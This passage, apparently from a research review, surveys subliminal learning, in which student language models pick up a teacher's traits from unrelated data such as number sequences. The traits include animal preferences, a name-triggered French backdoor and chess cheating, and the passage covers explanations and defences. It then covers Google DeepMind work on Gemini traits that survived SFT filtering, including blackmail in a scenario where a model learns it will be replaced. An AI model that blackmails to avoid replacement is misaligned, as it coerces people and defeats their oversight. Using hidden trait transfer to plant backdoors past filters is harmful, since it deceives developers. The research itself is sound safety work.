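In language models, the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training method. The original study found transfer in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, but *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) notes that it was much weaker than in OpenAI's models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested prompted teachers on four models and found meaningful preference transfer in only one. Yet when Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher with a hidden preference for cats, their student chose cats in 91.1% of answers. Their control student chose cats in 2.9%, and the original model in 3.1%.

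The prompts given to the teacher also made a large difference. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a student trained on random numbers chose cats 90.8% of the time, one trained on random gibberish 63.1%, and one trained on responses to medical questions 34.3%. They interpret this as similar to the result with noise images in the digit experiment, in that less constrained prompts expose more of the teacher's preference.

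The fine-tuning method may matter most. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is typically absent when all the weights are trained, but can be strong with LoRA or an explicit penalty on changing the model. The theorem does not explain this difference, because it covers both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It gives the sign of the first-order effect but not its size, and the effect may be too small to notice in full fine-tuning. The most reliable of the original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models.

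Fine-tuning an open-weight model with LoRA therefore favours the effect. A null result from one setup is weak evidence about another. Researchers disagree about what in the numbers the student learns from, and the next section compares their explanations.

### From favourite animals to skills and backdoors

A favourite animal is a very simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Cloud and colleagues listed this as a limitation, and one of them mentioned on LessWrong that they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour. *Subliminal Steering* reports that prompted teachers also failed to transmit a belief as specific as "AI is superior to humans".

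In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer more complex traits and partly succeeded with four. They used recent Qwen models, and the teacher and student always shared a base model. The table gives their main results.

| Trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network's outputs (share of variance explained) | Word lists and general answers | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
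| Counting letters (accuracy) | General answers | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French after a female name | Number sequences | 0.0% after a male name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The first task tests whether a student can acquire a skill it entirely lacked. Dubiński and colleagues created a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others by an arbitrary rule. No pretraining text could contain the rule, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words from its output. Predictions from a student trained on this text explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs. A linear formula fitted to the real examples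 explains 27%, so the student had learned something about the nonlinear part of the rule.

That was the best of three random networks. For the other two, the students explained 21% and 25% of the variance, slightly less than the linear formula did. All three students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student that learned from the sampled text alone explained none of the variance, although it did learn the answer format. All its answers consisted of four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of the original model's. The entirely new skill therefore transferred only when the student also learned from the probabilities, and then only partially.

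The French example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, so the student has to learn both the behaviour and its trigger. Students answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that even the teacher had not seen in training, and never after a male name. For female names from the teacher's training, the three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The researchers had kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which a developer trying to avoid leakage would not do. These students learned from probabilities too. In a separate run with sampled text, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

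Of the four traits, cheating at chess is the closest to a kind of misbehaviour that worries developers. The model plays against a strong chess program and can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Dubiński and colleagues made the teacher cheat by steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it runs. Its students, trained only on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities for them, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. Students of unsteered teachers, and of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers does not by itself make a model cheat.

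The letter-counting experiment is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, because the student trained on plain sampled text. The teacher had learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and then answered 11,000 general instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. With LoRA on all the linear layers, training on these answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%. Restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student, which is not standard practice, raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. The best system prompt the researchers found reached only 29.8%, so the training did more than remind the student to count carefully.

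The same letter-counting task also tested whether transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. After training on the Qwen teacher's answers, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano gave the right count on 9.5% of the test questions, compared with 9.3% for its control. Training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

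## What in the data carries the trait

Prompting a teacher model to prefer owls must slightly change the probabilities of some digits in the numbers it writes, because a student trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. Some proposed explanations concern which numbers carry the signal and others concern what changes inside the student, so more than one can be true.

### Numbers entangled with animals

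The earliest explanation, from the 2025 blog post *It's Owl in the Numbers* by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, is that some unrelated tokens are entangled, meaning that anything that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. This happens because the last step of a model's computation turns a vector with a few thousand entries, which summarises the text so far, into probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens. The vector has too few dimensions to give every token an independent direction. In the post's example, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher told to love owls gives "owl" a higher probability, and so writes "087" slightly more often. The student learns to write "087" more often, which raises its probability of writing "owl".

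A system prompt can test the link between numbers and animals without any training. Adding "You love the number 23" to Qwen2.5-7B's system prompt raised its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompt worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for fine-tuning on numbers. The two methods tended to succeed with the same animals, such as bears and penguins, and fail with the same ones, such as dogs and lions. Most animals' entangled numbers were also unusually common in the data from teachers that loved those animals.

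Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, however. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues stopped an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The rate of successful transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. The preference also transferred when Simon Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The idea of a single entangled token is also hard to apply to Qwen2.5, because that model splits "23" into two tokens.

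### A few positions hold most of the difference

Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2025. A teacher that loves owls and another that loves cats will pick the same digit at most positions when continuing the same list. The tokens at the rare positions where they would differ are called divergence tokens. To test whether these carry the trait, the researchers masked them from the training loss, so the student still received them as input but was not trained to predict them.

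Later papers disagree about how well masking worked, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a defence. Masking eliminated the effect according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mostly removed it according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), and weakened it according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). The last paper adds that training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer.

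The researchers also measured how concentrated the signal is. For each token in a teacher's output, they compared its probability under prompts that describe the trait with its probability under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 67% of a sequence's total gap for the owl-loving teacher and 71% for the malicious one.

Schrodi and colleagues also traced the signal to the network's early layers, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports independent evidence for this. Researchers can switch LoRA's added matrices on and off in a trained student. The student in this experiment was trained throughout with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Its preference for an animal survived when the matrices were active only at the word "Qwen", and only in the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) in the first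 half of the network. The preference disappeared when the matrices were active everywhere except in those blocks at that word.

These findings locate the signal, but they do not explain how a student gets from a few unusual digits to a fondness for owls.

### One direction in the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, from June 2026, offers an answer: the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations. Let $h_0(s,x)$ be the original model's internal activations for system prompt $s$ and user prompt $x$, and $h_S(s,x)$ the trained student's. The researchers define one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

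$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big], \qquad v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

The teacher's vector $v_T$ is the average change that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations, and the student's vector $v_S$ is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's. The cosine similarity between $v_S$ and $v_T$ rose steadily as students trained on the teacher's numbers, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on ordinary numbers.

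The strongest evidence comes from experiments that intervened on these vectors. When the researchers kept the trait prompt but removed $v_T$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. When they instead dropped the prompt and added $v_T$, students chose cats about twenty times as often as the original model did. Resetting the student's activations along $v_S$ to their original values removed more than half of the trait behaviour. The vector therefore explains much of the effect but not all of it, as the paper acknowledges.

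This account also predicts which traits transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly adding the animal's $v_T$ directly to the original model changed its preferences. The strength of this effect correlated at 0.75 with how often trained students chose the animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and fine-tuning did not transfer the preference either. Students trained on data from teachers steered in random directions learned those directions but showed no recognisable trait. The student seems to learn the teacher's direction in every case, but a trait appears only if that direction already corresponds to one in the model.

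Lists of numbers can transmit such a direction because adding it to a model slightly changes which digits the model produces. A vector for cats also makes the model write about cats, and filtering removes that text but leaves the changed digits in the data. In one test, adding $v_T$ to the untrained model made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, closing 32% of the gap between no prompt and the cat prompt.

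*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compared this account with entanglement on a larger set of traits. The researchers trained students on the outputs of teachers with 30 different favourite colours, and did the same for cities, animals and trees. They then measured how much each student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers rose, not just the teacher's favourite. Across twelve settings, the correlation between these gains and the effect of adding the teacher's vector ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The correlations were weaker for two measures based on entangled tokens, ranging from −0.13 to 0.44.

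In about 75% of cases in the same experiments, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The usual test for transfer checks only for the exact trait, so it may miss a closely related one.

### Noise in the shared weights

The side effects on digits may have a meaning that nobody has noticed, or they may be accidents of one model's weights. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should obscure them and weaken the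 transfer, whereas if accidental connections carried it, the noise should create more of them.

Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama across ten random seeds. This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose weights have no added noise, and Hadley and Gultepe say they have not shown that noise is the main cause in those models. Some earlier toy experiments also suggest that accidental structure can carry a trait. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* reports that suppressing this overlap in two small networks also suppressed subliminal learning.

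Hadley and Gultepe take their idea further by comparing the teacher to a random network, in which similar prompts, such as ones about tigers and lions, need not produce similar numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found evidence against this stronger version, as transfer was greater within groups of similar traits than between them in all 30 conditions tested. The link between an animal and its digits may well be accidental, but the links for similar animals seem to overlap.

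Findings on steering vectors conflict more directly. Hadley and Gultepe agree that students of steered teachers learn the teacher's vector, but they report that students of prompted teachers do not, although these students acquired equally strong preferences. These students' activations showed little similarity to a vector for the animal. When the researchers froze the student and trained only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, the preference did not transfer reliably.

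Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built their comparison vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas the other study used activations produced by the teacher's own system prompt, so the two vectors may point in different directions. Hadley and Gultepe also applied their trained vector at a single middle or late layer, while the other study got its best results for Qwen by applying the student's vector at every layer. The two studies also ran their main experiments on different models. Until someone runs both tests on the same set of students, the steering account is secure for steered teachers and plausible for prompted ones.

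### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

A more serious challenge is that all of this might depend on one fine-tuning method. LoRA trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to each original weight matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which training can change the matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* varied the rank from 1 to 512 and trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. With a cat-loving teacher, the Qwen2.5-7B student chose cats 10.7% of the time at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% before training. Preferences for the other animals that transferred also rose and then fell as rank increased, though with different peaks. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

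It also disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher chose wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

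The paper concludes that subliminal learning is fragile. But the table also implies that a student can appear free of the trait under one system prompt and show a strong preference under another.

This dependence on the prompt does not rule out a steering vector. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a student with the preference into the original model, which was running with a different prompt, the preference appeared there too. The signal therefore works in other contexts, but the student seems to learn to associate the trigger that produces it with the training prompt. At ranks below 64, a single direction in the trained matrices also recovered most of the effect.

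The claim about rank has not held up well. All the runs used the same learning rate, with $\alpha$ equal to $r$, and under that convention lower ranks need higher learning rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer only fell as rank increased, so the weak transfer seen earlier at the lowest ranks was a result of the learning rate. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 chose cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained chose them 3% of the time.

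Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more examples than LoRA at rank 2 to transfer the preference, but LoRA is not the only thing that makes transfer easier. Students at rank 256 barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the weight changes, these students acquired it about as strongly as students at rank 8 without a penalty. More data also helped, but repeating a small dataset helped much less than adding new examples. Low rank, the penalty and new data all push training towards simpler changes to the model, and the researchers suggest that a general preference is a simpler change than memorising many digits.

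Other set-ups support their interpretation. Training all the hidden weights of the previous section's digit classifier transferred the skill without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found that students could learn a steered teacher's vector when all their weights were trained, though less strongly than with LoRA. It also reports that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports similar results with plain gradient descent, and Feng and colleagues found that this method works with more data.

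"Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, though the paper was right that transfer depends heavily on the training set-up. Feng and colleagues' rates are also closer to a worst case than to a typical run, because at each rank they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest trait in a student that still wrote coherently. This kind of leakage looks unlikely when someone fully fine-tunes an open-weight model on 10,000 sampled answers, but the results don't support the same conclusion for LoRA, which many small experiments use.

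Whether a trait is detected also depends on the test. Feng and colleagues noticed that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. A study that counts only one-word answers would record these students as unaffected.

### A preference from random numbers, with no teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (November 2026) replaced the teacher with a random number generator, which they used to write replies to about 20,000 number prompts. After training Llama-3.2-1B on all the replies, they estimated from its gradients whether each number pushed the model towards or away from a chosen animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same replies while masking some of the numbers.

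Before training, the model named the elephant as its favourite animal 17% of the time. Masking the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised this to 80%, and masking the 27% that pushed hardest towards them lowered it to almost zero. Masking random numbers made little difference. The same method raised the preference for cats from 2% to 54%, but animals the model rarely chose, such as snakes and dragons, reached only 6% to 8%.

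The information about elephants came from the choice of which numbers to mask, not from the numbers themselves. That choice relied on links the model already had between numbers and animals, which supports the entanglement account's claim that such links exist. The links are specific to one model, since the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with a different random seed or data order.

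When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers from most pro-elephant to most anti-elephant and masked one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily, from 1% with the first tenth masked to 50% with the last. This suggests that the effect did not come from a few special tokens, and that nearly every number pushes the model slightly toward or away from elephants. In random data these pushes roughly cancel, but a biased teacher or a biased mask leaves a net push in one direction. The result doesn't refute the work on divergence tokens, because without a teacher there is no divergence to find.

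The experiment suggests that developers who filter training data by scoring examples with the student's own gradients could in principle introduce a preference while trying to remove one. The effect depended on the ranking, and masking raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28% when Long and Paulo took their scores from the untrained model. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Why it takes thousands of examples

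Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use at least 10,000 examples. A smaller dataset might contain too little information about the trait, or the information might be there but too noisy. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, distinguished these possibilities by using a teacher whose trait was a known steering vector. The student could learn only a steering vector, so the researchers could directly check how closely it matched the teacher's. Some students learned from the tokens the teacher had written, and others from the teacher's full probability distributions over tokens at the same positions.

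A few hundred sequences with full probabilities were enough for an almost perfect match, while even tens of thousands with sampled tokens gave a much worse one. The small dataset did contain the trait, and sampling a single token from each set of probabilities added the noise.

The mathematics extends the derivation in the previous section. There, the student's step was proportional to $J^{\top}FJ\Delta$, where $\Delta$ was the teacher's change. Here $\Delta$ is the teacher's steering vector and $J$ gives the effect of an added vector on the outputs. Take one direction in which $J^{\top}FJ$, averaged over the data, multiplies vectors by $\lambda$. This $\lambda$ is large if moving in that direction changes the numbers a lot. If the teacher's vector has size $\delta$ in that direction, and the student takes $k$ steps of size $\eta$ on $N$ sampled tokens, its expected squared error is approximately

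$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,\delta^2 \;+\; \frac{\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\big)^2}{N\lambda}.$$

The first term is the part of the trait that the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks with more steps. The second is the sampling noise the student has learned, and it grows with more steps towards $1/(N\lambda)$. Directions that barely affect the numbers have a small $\lambda$, so the student learns them slowly and with the most noise. New data reduces the second term, but repeating old data does not, because it contains the same sampling errors.

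The experiments matched this prediction. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. Drawing fresh answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested only steered teachers and students that learned a single vector, and they say that prompted teachers and LoRA students may behave differently. But their result is consistent with that of Dubiński and colleagues, who found that an entirely new skill transferred through probabilities but not through sampled text. It also suggests that the data requirement offers little protection in multi-teacher distillation, where the student learns directly from the teachers' probabilities.

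### What the explanations predict about blocking

Most of these accounts can be combined into one explanation. The trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations, largely in one direction. This shift changes the digits at a minority of positions because of accidental overlaps in the weights. A student with the same weights can reduce its loss on those digits by adopting the same shift, and does so most readily when the training method favours simple changes. The accounts still conflict on how well a single direction describes the students of prompted teachers, and on how much of the signal lies in a few tokens.

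The entangled-token and divergence-token explanations suggest different ways to prevent transfer. If entangled tokens carried the trait, a developer could block it by stopping the teacher from writing unlikely tokens, but that only halved the transfer of a preference for owls. If divergence tokens carry it, masking them should work better. But finding them requires comparing the teacher with versions that have other traits, and a developer who does not know what trait to look for cannot easily choose those versions.

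The evidence on early layers suggests that freezing them during training might help block the transfer. So far, that evidence comes mainly from switching parts of a trained student on and off, which shows where that student stored the preference. A student trained with frozen early layers might store it elsewhere.

On the steering account, a developer might block the trait by preventing the student from moving in the trait's direction. This again requires knowing the trait, or at least having a list of candidates. Hadley and Gultepe found that a model's gradients on a steered teacher's numbers pointed partly towards the teacher's vector, so a developer might be able to find the direction before training. But they doubt they would have recognised this signal without the right vectors for comparison, and their method found nothing in data from prompted teachers. If they are also right that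 students of prompted teachers do not learn a single vector, blocking one direction would leave much of the trait intact. A later section covers tests of such defences.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, low ranks and weight penalties strengthened transfer, so simply limiting how far the weights can move may make transfer worse.

Giving the student a different base model doesn't require knowing what the trait is, and every explanation here predicts that it should greatly weaken this kind of transfer. Even a model from the same family may be different enough. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a cat-loving copy of the same model, and its rate of choosing cats rose by 65.7 percentage points. The same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 points in Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes. However, the prediction applies only to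 signals that depend on a model's particular weights, so a student with any base model can still learn a trait from data whose meaning hints at it.

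## Gemini traits that survived filtering

In the owl experiments, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose, but Gemini models developed unwanted traits during ordinary training. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two informal updates on where these traits came from. A trait remained when the team deleted the training examples most closely related to it, but disappeared when they kept the prompts from those examples and replaced the responses with another model's.

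### Most of the behaviour was there after SFT

Gemini models go through pretraining, SFT and then further stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT on Gemini's usual data. The tests included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat on a speed test. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had other models check the reasoning and answers for unwanted behaviour.

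The SFT-only models scored similarly to the production models throughout, which the team had not expected. The team warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. Another asked how the models behaved before SFT, since the comparison does not separate the effects of SFT and pretraining.

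Reinforcement learning may also matter indirectly. If it gives one model a behaviour and that model writes SFT data for the next, the next model can inherit the behaviour through SFT alone. The team concluded that SFT was a good stage to intervene. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists both updates under research meant to reach production Gemini models.

### Three traits and their tests

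*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, posted 14 June 2026) studies three traits that Gemini showed after SFT and other models did not: negative emotion, doubt about the date, and blackmail.

The test for negative emotion comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026). The tester gives the model a task, often an unsolvable number puzzle, and repeatedly tells it that its answer is wrong. A judge rates the emotion in each response from 0 to 10. In the original study, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, scored 5 or higher in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every non-Google model. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised at length for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". When a second judge re-scored 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within one point of the first judge's. Google DeepMind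 used its own version of the test and reported the average rating.

Doubt about the date means that Gemini questions whether it is really 2026. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early case. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and when told the year was 2025, it accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery. The forum post *Gemini's hypothetical present* quotes reasoning in which Gemini treats a request for current news as a request for a "future forecast". To measure the trait, the team used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, and counted the responses in which a judge found scepticism about the date in the reasoning or the answer.

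This trait can be hard to detect. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, gave 64 such documents to each of three Gemini Flash models, and the judge flagged nothing. A reader of Google DeepMind's post found in a quick test that two Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more than a Qwen model did.

The blackmail test is a modified version of a scenario by Anthropic. As Willison explains in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model reads emails implying that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Anthropic tried its scenarios on 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models. Google DeepMind's score is the percentage of responses that a judge classifies as blackmail. Google DeepMind calls the scenario "highly contrived", so the score is weak evidence of how often Gemini would blackmail anyone in normal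 use.

### The same prompts with different teachers

To find which part of SFT caused these traits, the team compared Gemini 3 Flash's training with that of Olmo 3, which did not show the traits after SFT. Olmo is suitable because its post-training data are public. The two pipelines differ in their base models, prompts and responses, so comparing the finished models directly could not identify the cause. The team's method, "post-training diffing", changes each of these separately.

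The first run trains the Gemini base model on Olmo's prompts and responses. If a trait survives, it probably comes from pretraining, or from a gap in the SFT data that the base model fills with its own tendencies. If the trait disappears, the next run keeps Olmo's prompts but uses a Gemini model's responses. If the trait reappears, the responses must be the cause, because the base model and prompts are the same in both runs.

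The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model four times on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo 3's SFT data, and changed only the responses. One set of responses was Olmo's original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three sets.

Date doubt and blackmail persisted in students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not in those trained on Olmo's original data. Kimi's and GLM's responses gave results like Olmo's, so the difference was not peculiar to Olmo's data. Teachers with higher scores tended to have students with higher scores, but the students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often. The team takes this as evidence that students do not simply copy their teachers' traits.

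That comparison is complicated because a model can blackmail someone only if it identifies the opportunity. Olmo's reasoning almost never mentioned the opportunity, so its low score probably reflects limited ability. This matters less for the Gemini model trained on Olmo's data, which identified the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions but also had the lowest blackmail rate when it did.

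Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT data with Olmo's prompts, and stayed at about the same level whichever model wrote the responses. The cause seems to be specific to Gemini's SFT prompts. They may leave open how the model should react to repeated criticism, or the teacher may have given frustrated responses to some of them. Olmo's prompts may also be too unrelated to such situations for the choice of teacher to matter. The team did not investigate further.

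Pretraining appears to contribute as well, because the Gemini base model showed more negative emotion than the Olmo base model after SFT on Olmo data. Soligo and colleagues had the base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo continue the same partly written responses. Their base models, however, expressed broadly similar levels of distress, and post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From a neutral beginning, 6% of continuations by Gemma's chat version became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the chat versions of Qwen and Olmo. The two findings can both be right, because Soligo and colleagues tested Gemma rather than Gemini and did not apply SFT to the base models.

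### Replacement removed traits that deletion did not

The team then mixed Gemini's responses with Olmo's original ones. When the team chose at random which prompts got which response, doubt about the date rose steadily with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini responses seemed to be enough to produce the behavior. Neither pattern suggests that a trait depends on a few special examples.

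For more targeted tests, another model labelled the prompts by what either response contained. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a response that mentioned a date and 540 had one that involved role-play. The team varied how they treated these related prompts and kept the rest the same. The table shows only whether date doubt appeared when they varied the treatment of the 734 date prompts. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-play prompts.

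| Responses to all other prompts | Gemini's responses to related prompts | Related prompts deleted | Olmo's responses to related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Trait | Trait | No trait |
| Olmo's | Trait | No trait | No trait |

Whether the trait appeared depended on the responses to the related prompts if the data included them, and on the responses to the other prompts if it didn't. Deleting the related prompts from Gemini's data therefore had almost no effect, while replacing their responses removed the trait. Google DeepMind reports that deletion had also failed for negative emotion in Gemini's own SFT data. As the next section covers, Conmy largely reproduced this difference between deletion and replacement for blackmail in open-weight models.

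None of the other groups of prompts affected date doubt more than a random group of the same size, but almost all of them affected blackmail. Replacing Olmo's responses with Gemini's on just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, was enough to increase blackmail. At least one of the two teachers had refused to answer each of these prompts.

The team's explanation is that Gemini readily plays roles, and that a student that learns to do the same also plays the blackmailer when a scenario invites it. This is plausible for such an artificial test, but the effect of the WildGuardMix prompts suggests role-play may not be the only cause. However, some of those prompts may themselves involve role-play, a common way to coax harmful answers out of a model.

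### Why deletion and replacement differ

Deleting the date prompts leaves 9,266 other prompts. If Gemini wrote the responses to those, the student still learns from thousands of examples of Gemini's reasoning and apparently generalises from them to dates. The remaining data contains no examples of a different way to treat dates. Replacement provides 734 such examples, in which another model responds to date prompts without Gemini's doubts.

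To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that responses to unrelated prompts push the student towards the trait by +1 if Gemini wrote them and −1 if Olmo did. Responses to related prompts contribute +3 or −3, or 0 if deleted. If Gemini wrote all the responses, the total is +4. Deleting the responses to related prompts reduces it to +1, which is still positive, but replacing them with Olmo's reduces it to −2. The other row of the table gives +2, −1 and −4, so the sign is right in all six cases.

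The sums predict the size of the effect less well. Deletion cuts the total from +4 to +1 but barely lowered the rate in the experiment. A levelling-off of the effect once the total was clearly positive would explain this, but then date doubt should have risen more sharply with random mixing, and the team observed a steady rise.

The same redundancy affects training data attribution, which tries to find the examples that caused a behaviour. Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. If any one of several large groups of examples is enough to produce the trait, removing one group changes nothing, and that group wrongly appears to have had no influence. Replacing the group's responses can reveal its influence because the new responses are evidence against the trait. Replacement also keeps the prompts and dataset size constant, so an experimenter can change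 a large share of the responses without leaving so little data that the student overfits.

Google DeepMind compares this to activation patching, in which researchers study what a component of a network does by replacing its activity with activity recorded on another input. They usually do that rather than set the activity to zero, which can put the network in an unnatural state.

A practical weakness of replacement is that someone must first identify the related prompts. The team chose most of its groups by guessing. Conmy notes that the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance, and that the team found it after noticing that one part of the data with a lot of role-play had a large effect. The alternative is to replace every response, which amounts to choosing another teacher. The team has not yet tried replacing responses to Gemini's own SFT prompts, so it has not shown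 that a small replacement would remove these traits from a production model.

### Seven hypotheses

Before the experiments, the team listed seven reasons why filtering might fail. The last column shows where each reason stood afterward for date doubt and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | Proposed cause | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples of the trait pass the filter, and the student develops a stronger form | Open |
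| Subliminal learning | The responses carry the trait in patterns unrelated to it | Weakened |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the student that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened |
| Persona from post-training | The student infers from the responses a character that would also have the trait | Open, with mild support |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts leave the behaviour open, so the student falls back on pretraining | Weakened |
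| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait, however good the responses | Weakened |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Weakened |

The comparison of teachers counts against the last three explanations. Training the same base model on the same prompts gave different results when the responses came from different teachers, so neither pretraining nor the prompts alone can explain these two traits. Prompt-based explanations remain plausible for negative emotion, though.

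The team considers subliminal learning unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, since the *Nature* version of the owl research allows for transfer between models that are only "behaviourally matched", and two Gemini models may behave alike. Another possible explanation is that the student adopts a complete Gemini character from pretraining. In that case, all three traits should have responded to the change of teacher in the same way, and negative emotion did not. Conmy also found that Gemma's negative emotion still passed to a Qwen model after every response that named Google or Gemma was removed, which is further evidence against this explanation.

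### Characters and bundles of traits

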